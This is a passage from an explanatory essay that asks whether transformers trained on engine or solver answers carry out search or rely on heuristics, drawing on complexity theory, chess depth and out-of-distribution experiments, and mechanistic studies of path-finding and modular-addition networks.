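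*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that proofs of this kind replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and then connect these circuits, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. But if the precision stays at a constant number of bits as inputs grow, the transformer falls into a weaker class and cannot even compute whether most of its input bits are 1.

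To show that a transformer cannot solve a problem, one also needs to know that the problem lies outside TC⁰, and this usually depends on an unproved assumption. Deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a directed graph (a set of points joined by one-way arrows) is outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ is smaller than NL, a class that includes this problem. Solving systems of linear equations is outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Both assumptions are standard, but whether TC⁰ equals P was still open in August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta.

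Writing intermediate steps can lift the limit, though not for a network that has to answer in a single pass. Each token written becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a 16-layer network that writes 100 steps can pass information through about 1,600 layers in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n. If it grows only with the logarithm of n, the steps add little or nothing. About n steps are enough to simulate any finite-state machine, a simple device that updates one of a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol. About n² steps are enough to find paths in directed graphs. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently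 Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

### Doubling the distance

How far a network can search in a single pass depends heavily on the algorithm. Suppose eight arrows lead in a chain from A to I. If each layer follows one arrow, the network needs eight layers, and L layers reach a distance of L. Merging paths is much faster. One layer joins A→B and B→C into a path from A to C, and does the same along the whole chain. The next joins A→C and C→E into a path from A to E. A third joins A→E and E→I, which completes the route. Formally, let R_l(i, j) mean that a path of at most 2^l arrows leads from i to j. Then

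R_{l+1}(i, j) is true if R_l(i, k) and R_l(k, j) are both true for some k.

R_0 contains the single arrows and counts each point as connected to itself, so that shorter paths remain included. L merging layers can cover paths of up to 2^L arrows. With 16 layers, following one arrow per layer covers paths of up to 16 arrows, while merging can cover paths of up to 65,536.

A transformer can merge paths because a layer can combine information from any two tokens, however far apart the points they represent are in the graph. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contrasts this with networks that pass information only along the graph's connections, which need far more layers to tell whether a graph is connected. Researchers have also found small trained networks that merge paths.

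Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned the idea into a complete transformer design. For a graph with n points, it uses 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 for 2.1 billion. But it also adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so the larger network could never run.

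Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks of different depths to track the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. According to the line they fitted to their best results, networks with 6 layers could handle about 23 shuffles and networks with 24 layers about 310. Doubling the length of the series took about five more layers. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network, meaning how many numbers it keeps for each token, added only about seven shuffles. These trained networks came fairly close to what is theoretically possible. For path-finding, however, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes that transformers have more difficulty learning the task as graphs get larger.

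Chess is less suited to merging than path-finding is. Two paths always join into a longer one if the first ends where the second starts, but joining two lines of play doesn't establish a forced win, because that requires an answer to every reply the opponent could make. The network would also have to generate the other positions itself, since the input contains only one. With 30 legal moves each turn, there are about 810,000 possible lines after two moves by each side.

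### Depth-first search in a transformer

Depth-first search follows one path until it reaches the target or a dead end, then goes back to the last point with an untried arrow. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies transformers that write out this search one point at a time. Each forward pass produces only the next point, and the text written so far records where the search has been.

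They proved that adding a second layer greatly reduces the capacity this requires, meaning the amount of information that a layer can deliver to a single token. In a graph with N points, a one-layer transformer needs a capacity that grows as N², while two layers need about N log N. In their two-layer design, the first layer attaches each arrow's starting point to its end point. The second layer then scores the possible next steps. It gives a high score to each point that an arrow from the current point leads to, but cancels that score if the record already contains the point. It gives a lower score to the point from which the search first arrived. The network moves to the point with the highest score, so it goes back only when no arrow from the current point leads to a new one.

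With more layers, the network can also check whether a step leads towards a nearby target. A transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can detect a target up to 1 + 2^(k−3) arrows away, which is 2 arrows with three layers, 5 with five and 8,193 with sixteen. The range grows this quickly because each extra layer merges paths as before. But the check only shows whether the target is within range, so the search may still take a roundabout route, and it isn't guaranteed to be faster in the worst case.

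Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce the two-layer search. They fixed the first layer in advance and trained the second on one small graph with its points relabelled in every possible way. The trained network generalised to graphs outside the training data. In a test on 300 random 16-point graphs, it eventually chose a valid step in all 64,325 situations.

Even a shallow transformer can therefore learn to search from examples. But this one searches over many forward passes, uses its own written record as memory, and learns from examples that show every step. A chess network that learns only the engine's final answers and must answer in one pass has none of these advantages.

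### Depth on a fixed chessboard

TC⁰ results describe what happens as inputs grow, but the chess network always reads the board as 77 characters. With enough gates, a circuit of fixed depth can compute any function of inputs this short, because it can check for every possible input separately, much as a lookup table does. The TC⁰ limit therefore rules out nothing in ordinary chess. Merrill and Sabharwal note in discussing their 2022 result that transformers may easily solve the same hard problems when inputs are short. The theorems don't determine how much search can fit into 16 layers and 270 million weights, which would be more useful to know.

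Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth by experiment. They trained versions of a 9-million-weight network with different numbers of layers, and measured how many of 1,000 chess puzzles each version solved and how often it chose Stockfish's best move on ordinary test boards:

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
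| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

They suggest that a transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, in which case a deeper network could search further. The jump from 4 to 8 layers fits this idea, but it also fits a network that uses heuristics, because later layers can combine simple features, such as which squares a piece attacks, into more complicated ones.

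The plateau after 8 layers is just as ambiguous. Perhaps the network looks only a few moves ahead and 8 layers are enough for that. But Ruoss and colleagues kept the total number of weights constant, so the deeper networks were also narrower, and the lost width may have offset the benefit of extra depth. Deeper networks can also be harder to train. A training problem may explain why 4 layers scored 14 points lower than 2, a gap far too large to come from the choice of puzzles. The gaps among the three deepest networks are much smaller. With 1,000 puzzles, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the results don't show which of these depths is best.

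The puzzles are also a crude test of look-ahead. A network has to find every move of the solution, but it gets a new forward pass for each one, so it may solve a long puzzle by recognising one good move at a time. A better experiment would add layers while keeping the width fixed, and compare positions where the best move gains an advantage immediately with those where the gain comes several moves later. If the extra layers helped mainly when the gain was delayed, that would be some evidence for look-ahead, though better heuristics could produce the same pattern.

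## What behaviour on unfamiliar inputs reveals

A network with too little memory to store a full table of answers could still use search, heuristics or a mixture of the two. Inputs that are rare or impossible under the training distribution provide more evidence, because two algorithms that agree on every familiar input may disagree on these. For example, minimax and the Nim heuristic disagree once all three heaps hold counters.

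### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

An unfamiliar input helps distinguish between proposed algorithms only if they would answer it differently, so a researcher has to work out each algorithm's answer before choosing inputs. In Nim, for example, minimax and the heuristic give the same answers whenever one heap is empty, however large the other heaps are.

Before testing a network on unfamiliar inputs, researchers need to specify which rule it might be using, or how deep it might be searching and how it scores positions. Without those details, neither hypothesis is testable. The claim that the network uses heuristics predicts no particular answer, because someone can always invent a rule afterwards that fits whatever the network did. The claim that it searches is nearly as flexible, since a wrong answer may come from a search that was too shallow or scored positions badly.

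McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran a test of this kind on language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. A simple heuristic is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", so the researchers used a test set full of such pairs. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

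On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs with subject and object swapped, the scores ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. Guessing would score 50%, so a score near zero is strong evidence for the heuristic, which gets all of these pairs wrong. A copy that scores 66% does not apply the heuristic consistently, but the score does not show what it does instead. No copy scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers". Even the copies that did best on swapped pairs therefore relied on word overlap, or something like it, for passives.

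D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar divergence in image recognition. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform equally well on new examples from the training distribution. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The wider spread suggests that the training data only partly determined how the networks handled pixelated images, and that the rest depended on chance. If pixelation had only made the images harder, all 50 networks should have lost about the same amount of accuracy.

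Networks that give different answers on unfamiliar inputs may still use the same kind of algorithm, because each could rely on a different set of heuristics. For the BERT copies, there is some evidence of a deeper difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the copies that coped with word overlap and the copies that failed lie in separate "basins", which are regions of low loss with higher-loss weight settings between them.

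In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The other also requires them to nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "())(()", which has three of each but closes a parenthesis before opening it. Many networks consistently followed the counting rule, and many others consistently followed the nesting rule.

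A third, smaller group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These networks could not have used that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong and would have scored only about 75%. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. An unfamiliar input can therefore trigger a heuristic that plays no part in a network's normal behaviour. The test shows what the network does on that input, but concluding that the same algorithm runs on other inputs requires a further assumption.

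### The searchless chess network on new boards

Ruoss and colleagues trained their largest network on 15.3 billion Stockfish values and tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles. The network solved 95.4%, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied those values. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a board in the training set. In fast games against humans on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, a measure of playing strength based on results against rated opponents.

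Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but the rating fell to 2299 when the network played mostly against bots. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in long games.

Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorisation because most of the boards were new, and they infer that training distilled an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm into the network. Ruling out memorisation is sound if it means recalling whole positions. But if "algorithm" means the procedure, the inference about Stockfish's algorithm does not follow. The results show that the network approximates the function Stockfish computes, including on new boards, but heuristics work on new boards too. For example, a rule about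 kings trapped behind their own pawns applies to any board with that pattern, even if the exact position has never occurred before.

Their comparison with other programs shows how little a puzzle score reveals about method:

| Program | Builds a search tree | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
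| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

AlphaZero with its tree search solved almost exactly as many puzzles as two programs that built no tree. Puzzle scores are not even a reliable guide to playing strength. The move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, solved far fewer puzzles than Ruoss and colleagues' network but was about as strong in the tournament. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a later Leela network further on puzzles alone, it became much better at tactics but lost about 260 rating points.

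A much smaller network can also do well on new puzzles. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a network with 25 million weights on 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles, each labelled with its best move. It solved 74.5% of a set of unseen puzzles that required checkmate in one, two or three moves, compared with 63.7% for Stockfish at its weakest setting. A second version, trained on 54,681 positions from engine games, solved 2.1% and often made illegal moves. Tang attributes the first network's success to pattern-matching, which is plausible for so small a network. But removing exact duplicates from the test set rules out only recall, so the result doesn't establish pattern-matching. The inference by Ruoss and colleagues has the same gap in the opposite direction. Comparing Tang's two versions doesn't settle the question, because the first had about 245 times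 as much training data.

The games offer some informal evidence about look-ahead. Strong players who reviewed them for Ruoss and colleagues found that most losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network strongly favoured a capture and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. One move later, the network's estimate agreed with Stockfish's. Its earlier estimate evidently did not take into account how it would rate the position it was about to reach. But a search that stops after a few moves also makes mistakes like this.

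### Dithering in won positions

In completely won positions, the network sometimes switched from one winning plan to another without finishing the game, which looks like good evidence that it does not search. In one example, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. A normal chess engine would choose the faster mate.

But the labels did not distinguish the two moves. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such case as a 100% chance of winning. Other very strong moves could also fall into the top bin of the 128, which covers everything above about 99.2%. A network that ran a perfect search and then reported these labels would rate a mate in three and a mate in five equally, so tiny errors in its output would determine which it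 chose.

The problem is made worse because the network's input is only the current board, with no record of which plan it was following a move earlier or whether it is repeating positions. A search that started afresh each turn and treated all wins as equal could wander in the same way. Labels that recorded the distance to mate would make the test fairer, because a network that then kept missing the shortest mate would be failing at something it had been trained to do.

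Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem when the network played full games. If its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed the assessment, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The network's ratings therefore include some help from a real search in positions that were already won. The program also lowered the score of any move that would immediately cause a draw by repetition.

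### Removing a kind of position from training

Most new chess positions resemble old ones, so Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed a whole class of boards from the training data to make the new positions less familiar. They took the 528 million boards that Ruoss and colleagues had labelled with best moves and deleted about 2.5 million that could arise only after a pawn had turned into another piece. These boards had too many pieces of one type, such as three white queens, or had two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. The researchers then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's move, without restricting it to legal moves.

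They tested it on the deleted kinds of board and on starting positions with the back-rank pieces shuffled, including the 959 non-standard starts of Chess960, a chess variant that randomises the arrangement under certain rules. On the most extreme boards, White had two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone black king.

| Boards | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
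|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the deleted kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
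| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The high rates of legal moves show that the network had learned rules that apply well beyond its training boards. They provide little evidence about search, because a network can work out how a knight moves without considering what happens next. In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king. Looking at the opponent's reply would have revealed that the king could be captured. But 342 of these puzzle positions contained a pinned piece, so the network nearly always avoided this mistake, and it could have done so with just a rule about pins.

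The network solved 58.8% of the familiar puzzles from start to finish and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in sixteen. The result is evidence against any method that fails as soon as a third queen appears, but not against heuristics in general, since a rule about what a queen attacks can apply to each queen separately.

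The rates of agreement with Stockfish are harder to interpret, because puzzles usually have one good move while other positions may have several. Even a newer version of Stockfish matched the older version's label on only 63% of 100 familiar game positions. In the opening, the top-ten score means very little. At most 20 moves are legal, and Mészáros and colleagues estimate that only about 12 are realistic choices. If Stockfish's top ten came from those 12, picking one of the 12 at random would score 83%.

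The network's opening moves suggest that it uses a heuristic to choose them. In the 959 Chess960 starting positions, it advanced the queen's pawn or the queen's bishop's pawn two squares (d2 to d4 or c2 to c4) 695 times, although the pieces behind those pawns varied. Stockfish chose one of these moves 267 times. The network could still use another method later in the game.

On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, the network matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it could not adapt to these boards, but the training labels may explain part of the low score. All forced mates counted as equal in those labels, with ties broken arbitrarily. White's advantage is so large that many moves probably force mate, so the network could choose a winning move and still miss Stockfish's top ten. The share of its moves that were legal fell to 90.2%,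 which is better evidence of a real failure because the rules are the same on every board.

### Chess960 and two kinds of opponent

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against Stockfish at levels 0 to 4 out of 20, which the program weakens by adding noise to its search. In standard chess, the network came third of six, behind levels 4 and 3. In Chess960, it came fifth, ahead of only level 0, and its score fell from 61% to 36%. Stockfish at full strength had played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the network's rigid choice of first moves can't explain the drop. Ruoss and colleagues had seen a similar drop in their smallest network, whose Lichess rating fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960.

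Yet the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained had almost the same Lichess rating in standard chess (1550) as in Chess960 (1571). They suggest that this is because Stockfish searches the same way in both games, whereas people rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. Ratings are relative to other players, so they need not change if Chess960's shuffled starting position weakens everyone about equally.

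The network's opponents differed too much between standard chess and Chess960 for its two ratings to confirm this explanation. The network played humans in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and bots in the rest. The average opponent was rated 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. Each of the network's ratings also rests on only 100 games. The tournament is the better comparison because the network faced the same five opponents in both forms of chess.

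The drop in performance on Chess960 is consistent with a network that relies on heuristics for ordinary positions, but also with one that searches and scores the boards it reaches using what it learned from ordinary positions.

### How search can fail and heuristics can pass

A program can search and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a small Nim program tries every legal move and scores each resulting position with a rule learned from games with an empty heap: "The position is good for me if the two largest heaps are equal." From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it evaluates all twelve moves and cuts the 5 to 4, which loses. The simple heuristic makes the same losing move without comparing any alternatives. The two programs choose the same move whenever the three heaps are non-empty and of different sizes, so testing them on those positions cannot show which one searches.

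In Horde, another chess variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Ordinary Stockfish can't play it because its search aims at a checkmate that Black can never deliver, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a special version as the opponent. Their network came last in the Horde tournament but made legal moves 96% of the time and won 76 of its 500 games. A network can also find the right move internally and fail to play it. Miłosz and colleagues note that the last layer of a Leela network often replaced winning moves with safer ones.

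Conversely, a network that relies on heuristics can pass a test on unfamiliar boards because those boards may still contain familiar parts. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to control for this by testing language models at three levels of familiarity: well-known opening positions, positions reached by ten random moves from each side, and boards with randomly placed pieces. They treat only the random boards as a strict test because a model might handle the middle group by adapting known heuristics. They also measured how much value each move lost instead of whether it matched an engine's choice, which avoids penalising a different move that is just as good.

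The models' moves became worse and more often illegal as the positions became less familiar. On the random boards, models that wrote little or no reasoning before answering played about as badly as a program choosing legal moves at random. More reasoning helped, but each additional token brought a smaller relative gain on unfamiliar boards than on familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their most robust evidence of a failure to generalise. The models were general-purpose, so the results don't show how networks trained to copy a chess engine work. Even a high score would not have shown that a model searched, because a broad enough set of heuristics could cover random boards too.

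Pairs of nearly identical inputs make a sharper test, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. In the chess position with the undefended knight, moving Black's rook from a5 to a8 turns White's winning rook move into a blunder. A researcher could add a third white queen in a harmless corner of both boards, so that they fall outside the training distribution, and check whether the network's answer still changes. If the answer stayed the same, the network would not be looking one reply ahead on those boards. A change would rule out the simple open-file heuristic, but not one that also checks for defenders on the last rank. Such tests can eliminate named heuristics one at a time, but a more elaborate one always remains possible.

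### Response times

Sternberg's timings gave evidence of how people search their memory, but a fixed forward pass takes equally long for every position, so timing it gives no such evidence. Timing a whole chess program can still reveal what the code around the network does. Ruoss and colleagues timed several programs on 1,000 opening positions. AlphaZero took an average of 4.5 milliseconds when it used only its move-choosing network, which needs one pass per board, and 127 milliseconds when it used only its value network, because the program ran it separately for each legal move. The ratio is about 28, close to the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position. A psychologist who knew nothing about the code could have guessed from these times that the second program compares the moves one by one, but could not have worked out what happens within each pass.

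A network can't spend longer on a hard position, so it makes more errors instead. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 93.9% of a large set of puzzles but only 77% of those that required mate in four. A search that ran out of layers would miss longer mates, but heuristics would also fail more often on them because more details matter. A sudden drop at a particular length would be stronger evidence of a limit on look-ahead, unless mates of that length were also much rarer in the training data.

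## What small networks trained on the same answers turned out to compute

When a network is small and its task is simple, researchers can trace much of its computation directly instead of inferring it from the answers. They train a network only on the answers to a task such as finding a route or adding two numbers, then examine its activations to work out how it produces the answers.

Five arrows connect six points: A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E and B→F. A route from A to E that has reached B can continue to C or F. F is a dead end, so every correct path-finding program gives C as the next point. Three groups trained transformers on problems of this kind and found three different procedures in them.

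### Working backward from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a transformer with 6 layers and 1.2 million weights on 150,000 trees of 16 points each. In a tree, arrows lead outward from a root, and exactly one arrow leads into every other point. The network reads a list of the arrows, the goal and the root, then writes out the path one point at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

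In the example, the first layer attaches the start of each arrow to its end, so the entry for E also contains D. It also copies the goal, E, to the position where the network will write its next point. The second layer finds the arrow that ends at E and adds its start, D. The third layer adds C and the fourth adds B. Since B is the current point, the next step is C. The first layer only prepares the list, so the six layers can climb at most five arrows this way.

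Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a kind of activation patching in which the replacement should make no difference if the explanation is correct. In their account, the third layer's output depends only on which point lies two arrows above the goal, so they replaced that output with the one from a different tree with the same point in that position. They did the same for the other layers. For paths of up to five arrows, the network kept close to 100% of its advantage over random guessing.

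On longer paths, the network also climbs from several other points at once. It stores these partial paths at positions in the input whose original contents it no longer needs, then joins the ones that overlap. Replacing the stored paths did not affect performance on routes of up to four arrows and had very little effect at five, but it made performance considerably worse on longer routes. The last two layers add a fallback, which favours points that come directly after the current one and are not dead ends. In the example, the fallback would also pick C over F.

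The training lists were in random order, but the analysis covers only lists that run from the outermost points back to the root. The network may work slightly differently on other lists.

### Measuring distances between connections

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs with 3 to 10 points and two-way connections. A standard software library supplied the correct paths. After training on about a million examples, the two-layer network reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs it had never seen. One-layer networks could not learn the task.

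The procedure they propose is called spectral because it uses the eigenvectors of a matrix, which are the vectors that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. It gives each connection a position, so that connections a few steps apart usually end up close together. Two connections count as linked if they share a point. The matrix has a row and a column for each connection, with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where connections i and j are linked, and 0 elsewhere. Here dᵢ is the number of connections linked to i. The eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues supply the coordinates. If the example's arrows become two-way connections, the first of these eigenvectors gives:

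| Connection | A–B | B–F | B–C | C–D | D–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.15 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

To choose a step, the procedure measures how far each connection at the current point is from the connections at the target, and follows the closest one. At B, B–C is 0.75 away from D–E, while A–B and B–F are both about 1 away, so the route goes to C. At C, C–D is 0.05 away from D–E, so the route continues to D and then to E.

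Two findings suggested this procedure. In the second layer, one attention head (a part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens) concentrates on connections at the current point, and another on connections at the target. The distances between the network's internal representations of connections also resemble the spectral distances, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

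Cohen and colleagues then wrote the procedure as an ordinary program, which found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases. This is almost the same as the network's accuracy, but the program and the network could still fail on different graphs. The program needed only one coordinate for about 80% of graphs and more for the rest. Cohen and colleagues seem to have chosen the number of coordinates for each graph based on what worked, which the network cannot do.

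They also predicted that a network would need more than 45 numbers per token, because a graph with 10 points can have 45 connections. Networks with 64 numbers per token learned the task, and those with 32 failed. This result fits both the spectral method and any other method that stores something separate for each connection. Nobody altered the representations to see whether the route changed, so the evidence for the spectral method is weaker than the evidence for the backward climb. If the account is right, a network trained on a solver's answers learned a method that, as far as Cohen and colleagues know, no one had described.

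### Merging sets of reachable points

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues used graphs of up to 41 points, connected by arrows that never lead back to an earlier point. More than one arrow can lead into a point, so these graphs are not always trees. Given a start and a goal, a six-layer transformer had to name the next point on a path between them.

The network keeps a record for every point of which other points it can reach. Each layer extends these records by merging them:

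| Point | Reached by one arrow | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, C, F | B, C, D, E, F |
| B | C, F | C, D, F | C, D, E, F |
| C | D | D, E | D, E |
| D | E | E | E |
| F | none | none | none |

In the first merge, B's record gains D, which C can reach, and C's record gains E. In the second merge, B's record gains E as well. The goal is then in C's record but not in F's, so the next step is C. The range of the records can double with each layer, as in the path-merging designs described earlier.

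To check this, Saparov and colleagues changed the network's attention weights, which control how much information each token takes from each other token. They changed one weight at a time and recorded which ones mattered for the answer. They then altered parts of the input to find what information each important step relied on. They counted an input as explained only if an unbroken chain of merges connected every point on the correct path to the final output. They found such chains for almost all of the 2,000 inputs they examined in the successfully trained networks, but not in an untrained one. They add that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

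### A network that learned the textbook algorithm

Sometimes a network does learn a standard algorithm. Bellman–Ford is a textbook method for finding the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point. The estimate is 0 at the start and very large everywhere else. At each step, every point v updates its estimate d_v from those of its neighbours u:

d_v ← min over u of (d_u + w_uv)

Here w_uv is the length of the connection between u and v. Suppose S connects to T directly with length 7, and also through U, with length 2 from S to U and 3 from U to T. After one step, the estimates are 2 for U and 7 for T. After two steps, the estimate for T falls to 5.

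*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information along a graph's connections, to output these distances. The network had two layers, one for each step. The researchers scored the 18,240 links between its internal units by their effect on the output and found a circuit, or working subset, of 10 weights that carries out Bellman–Ford.

The design made this result much more likely, because each layer already took a minimum over neighbours and the training penalised unnecessary weights. Earlier theoretical work had shown that such a network must learn Bellman–Ford when trained on a suitable small set of graphs. Even so, the network gave accurate answers on new graphs long before training had reduced the circuit to its final form.

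He and colleagues also trained a network on two tasks at once, Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search, which finds the reachable points by spreading outward from the start. The network learned to use the Bellman–Ford distances to decide which points were reachable, so it gave the answers of a breadth-first search without running one.

### Which of these procedures are searches

Merging reachable sets is a search, as the term is used here, because it works out which points can be reached through each option, checks whether the goal is among them, and chooses accordingly. It handles all points in parallel. Bellman–Ford is also a search, because it compares alternative routes by length each time it takes a minimum.

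In the backward climb, the network looks ahead, because it uses points further along the route to choose the next one. But it doesn't search, because only one arrow leads into each point of a tree, so the network never has alternatives to compare. Joining partial paths comes closer to search, because the network generates several paths and uses only those that fit together.

The spectral method compares the connections at the current point but never generates the points beyond them. At most, it is a search one step deep, like the chess program that ran a value network on every legal move. The coordinates already contain the information it uses about the rest of the route.

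The fallback in the tree network raises or lowers the scores of possible next points, and the network picks the one with the highest score. That should not count as search by itself, because every network that picks from a fixed list of outputs scores all of them and takes the highest.

### Different training graphs, different procedures

The three transformers differed in size and in the kind of graph they received, so comparing them doesn't show why their procedures differed. Saparov and colleagues made a better comparison by training several versions of their network, changing only the training examples.

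In randomly generated graphs, looking one or two steps ahead is usually enough to choose the right arrow. A network trained on these graphs did badly when it had to look further, including at distances, such as five steps, that occasionally occurred in training. Another network, trained on a balanced mixture in which every distance was equally common and simple heuristics did not work, was nearly perfect on every test set. When the mixture stopped at 12 steps, the network also handled 13 and 14 but no more. Even with the balanced mixture, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger did not solve the problem.

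*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* reports a case in which the rival heuristic is known. Two-layer transformers were given random graphs of 20 points and had to determine, for every pair of points, whether a path joined them. They got every pair right in nearly all new random graphs. But they got every pair right in almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, or of two separate groups of ten in which every point was joined to all the others in its group.

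An analysis of a simplified transformer found two components in its weights. One follows connections from point to point, reaching further with each layer. The other predicts a path between two points if both have many connections. This is a good guess in a random graph, where well-connected points usually belong to the same large cluster. It fails on the two groups of ten, because every point has nine connections but 100 of the 190 pairs have no path.

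The simplified transformer can follow paths of up to 3^L connections with L layers, so two layers should be enough for the nine connections in each chain. But the training set contained many graphs with longer paths, which the network had no way of solving. When the researchers removed those graphs, both simplified and standard transformers learned the better procedure of following connections.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

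Hours on a clock follow modular addition. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the numbers wrap at 12. Networks trained on modular addition often represent numbers as points on a circle. For example, on a clock face with 0 in place of 12, 10 could be at 300° and 3 at 90°.

The *clock* procedure adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Since the network stores coordinates instead of angles, it has to use identities such as

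cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which multiply a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other.

The *pizza* procedure takes the midpoint of the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at an angle of 15° from the centre. The midpoints for 0 and 1, for 11 and 2, and for every other pair that adds up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

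To find the right line without multiplying the inputs, a network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which in effect doubles the angle. For a midpoint (x, y), it computes

α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2,

and gives each possible answer c the score α cos(30°c) + β sin(30°c). For 10 + 3, α is 0.183 and β is 0.095. The answer 1 scores 0.206, ahead of 0 with 0.183 and 2 with 0.174. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this calculation.

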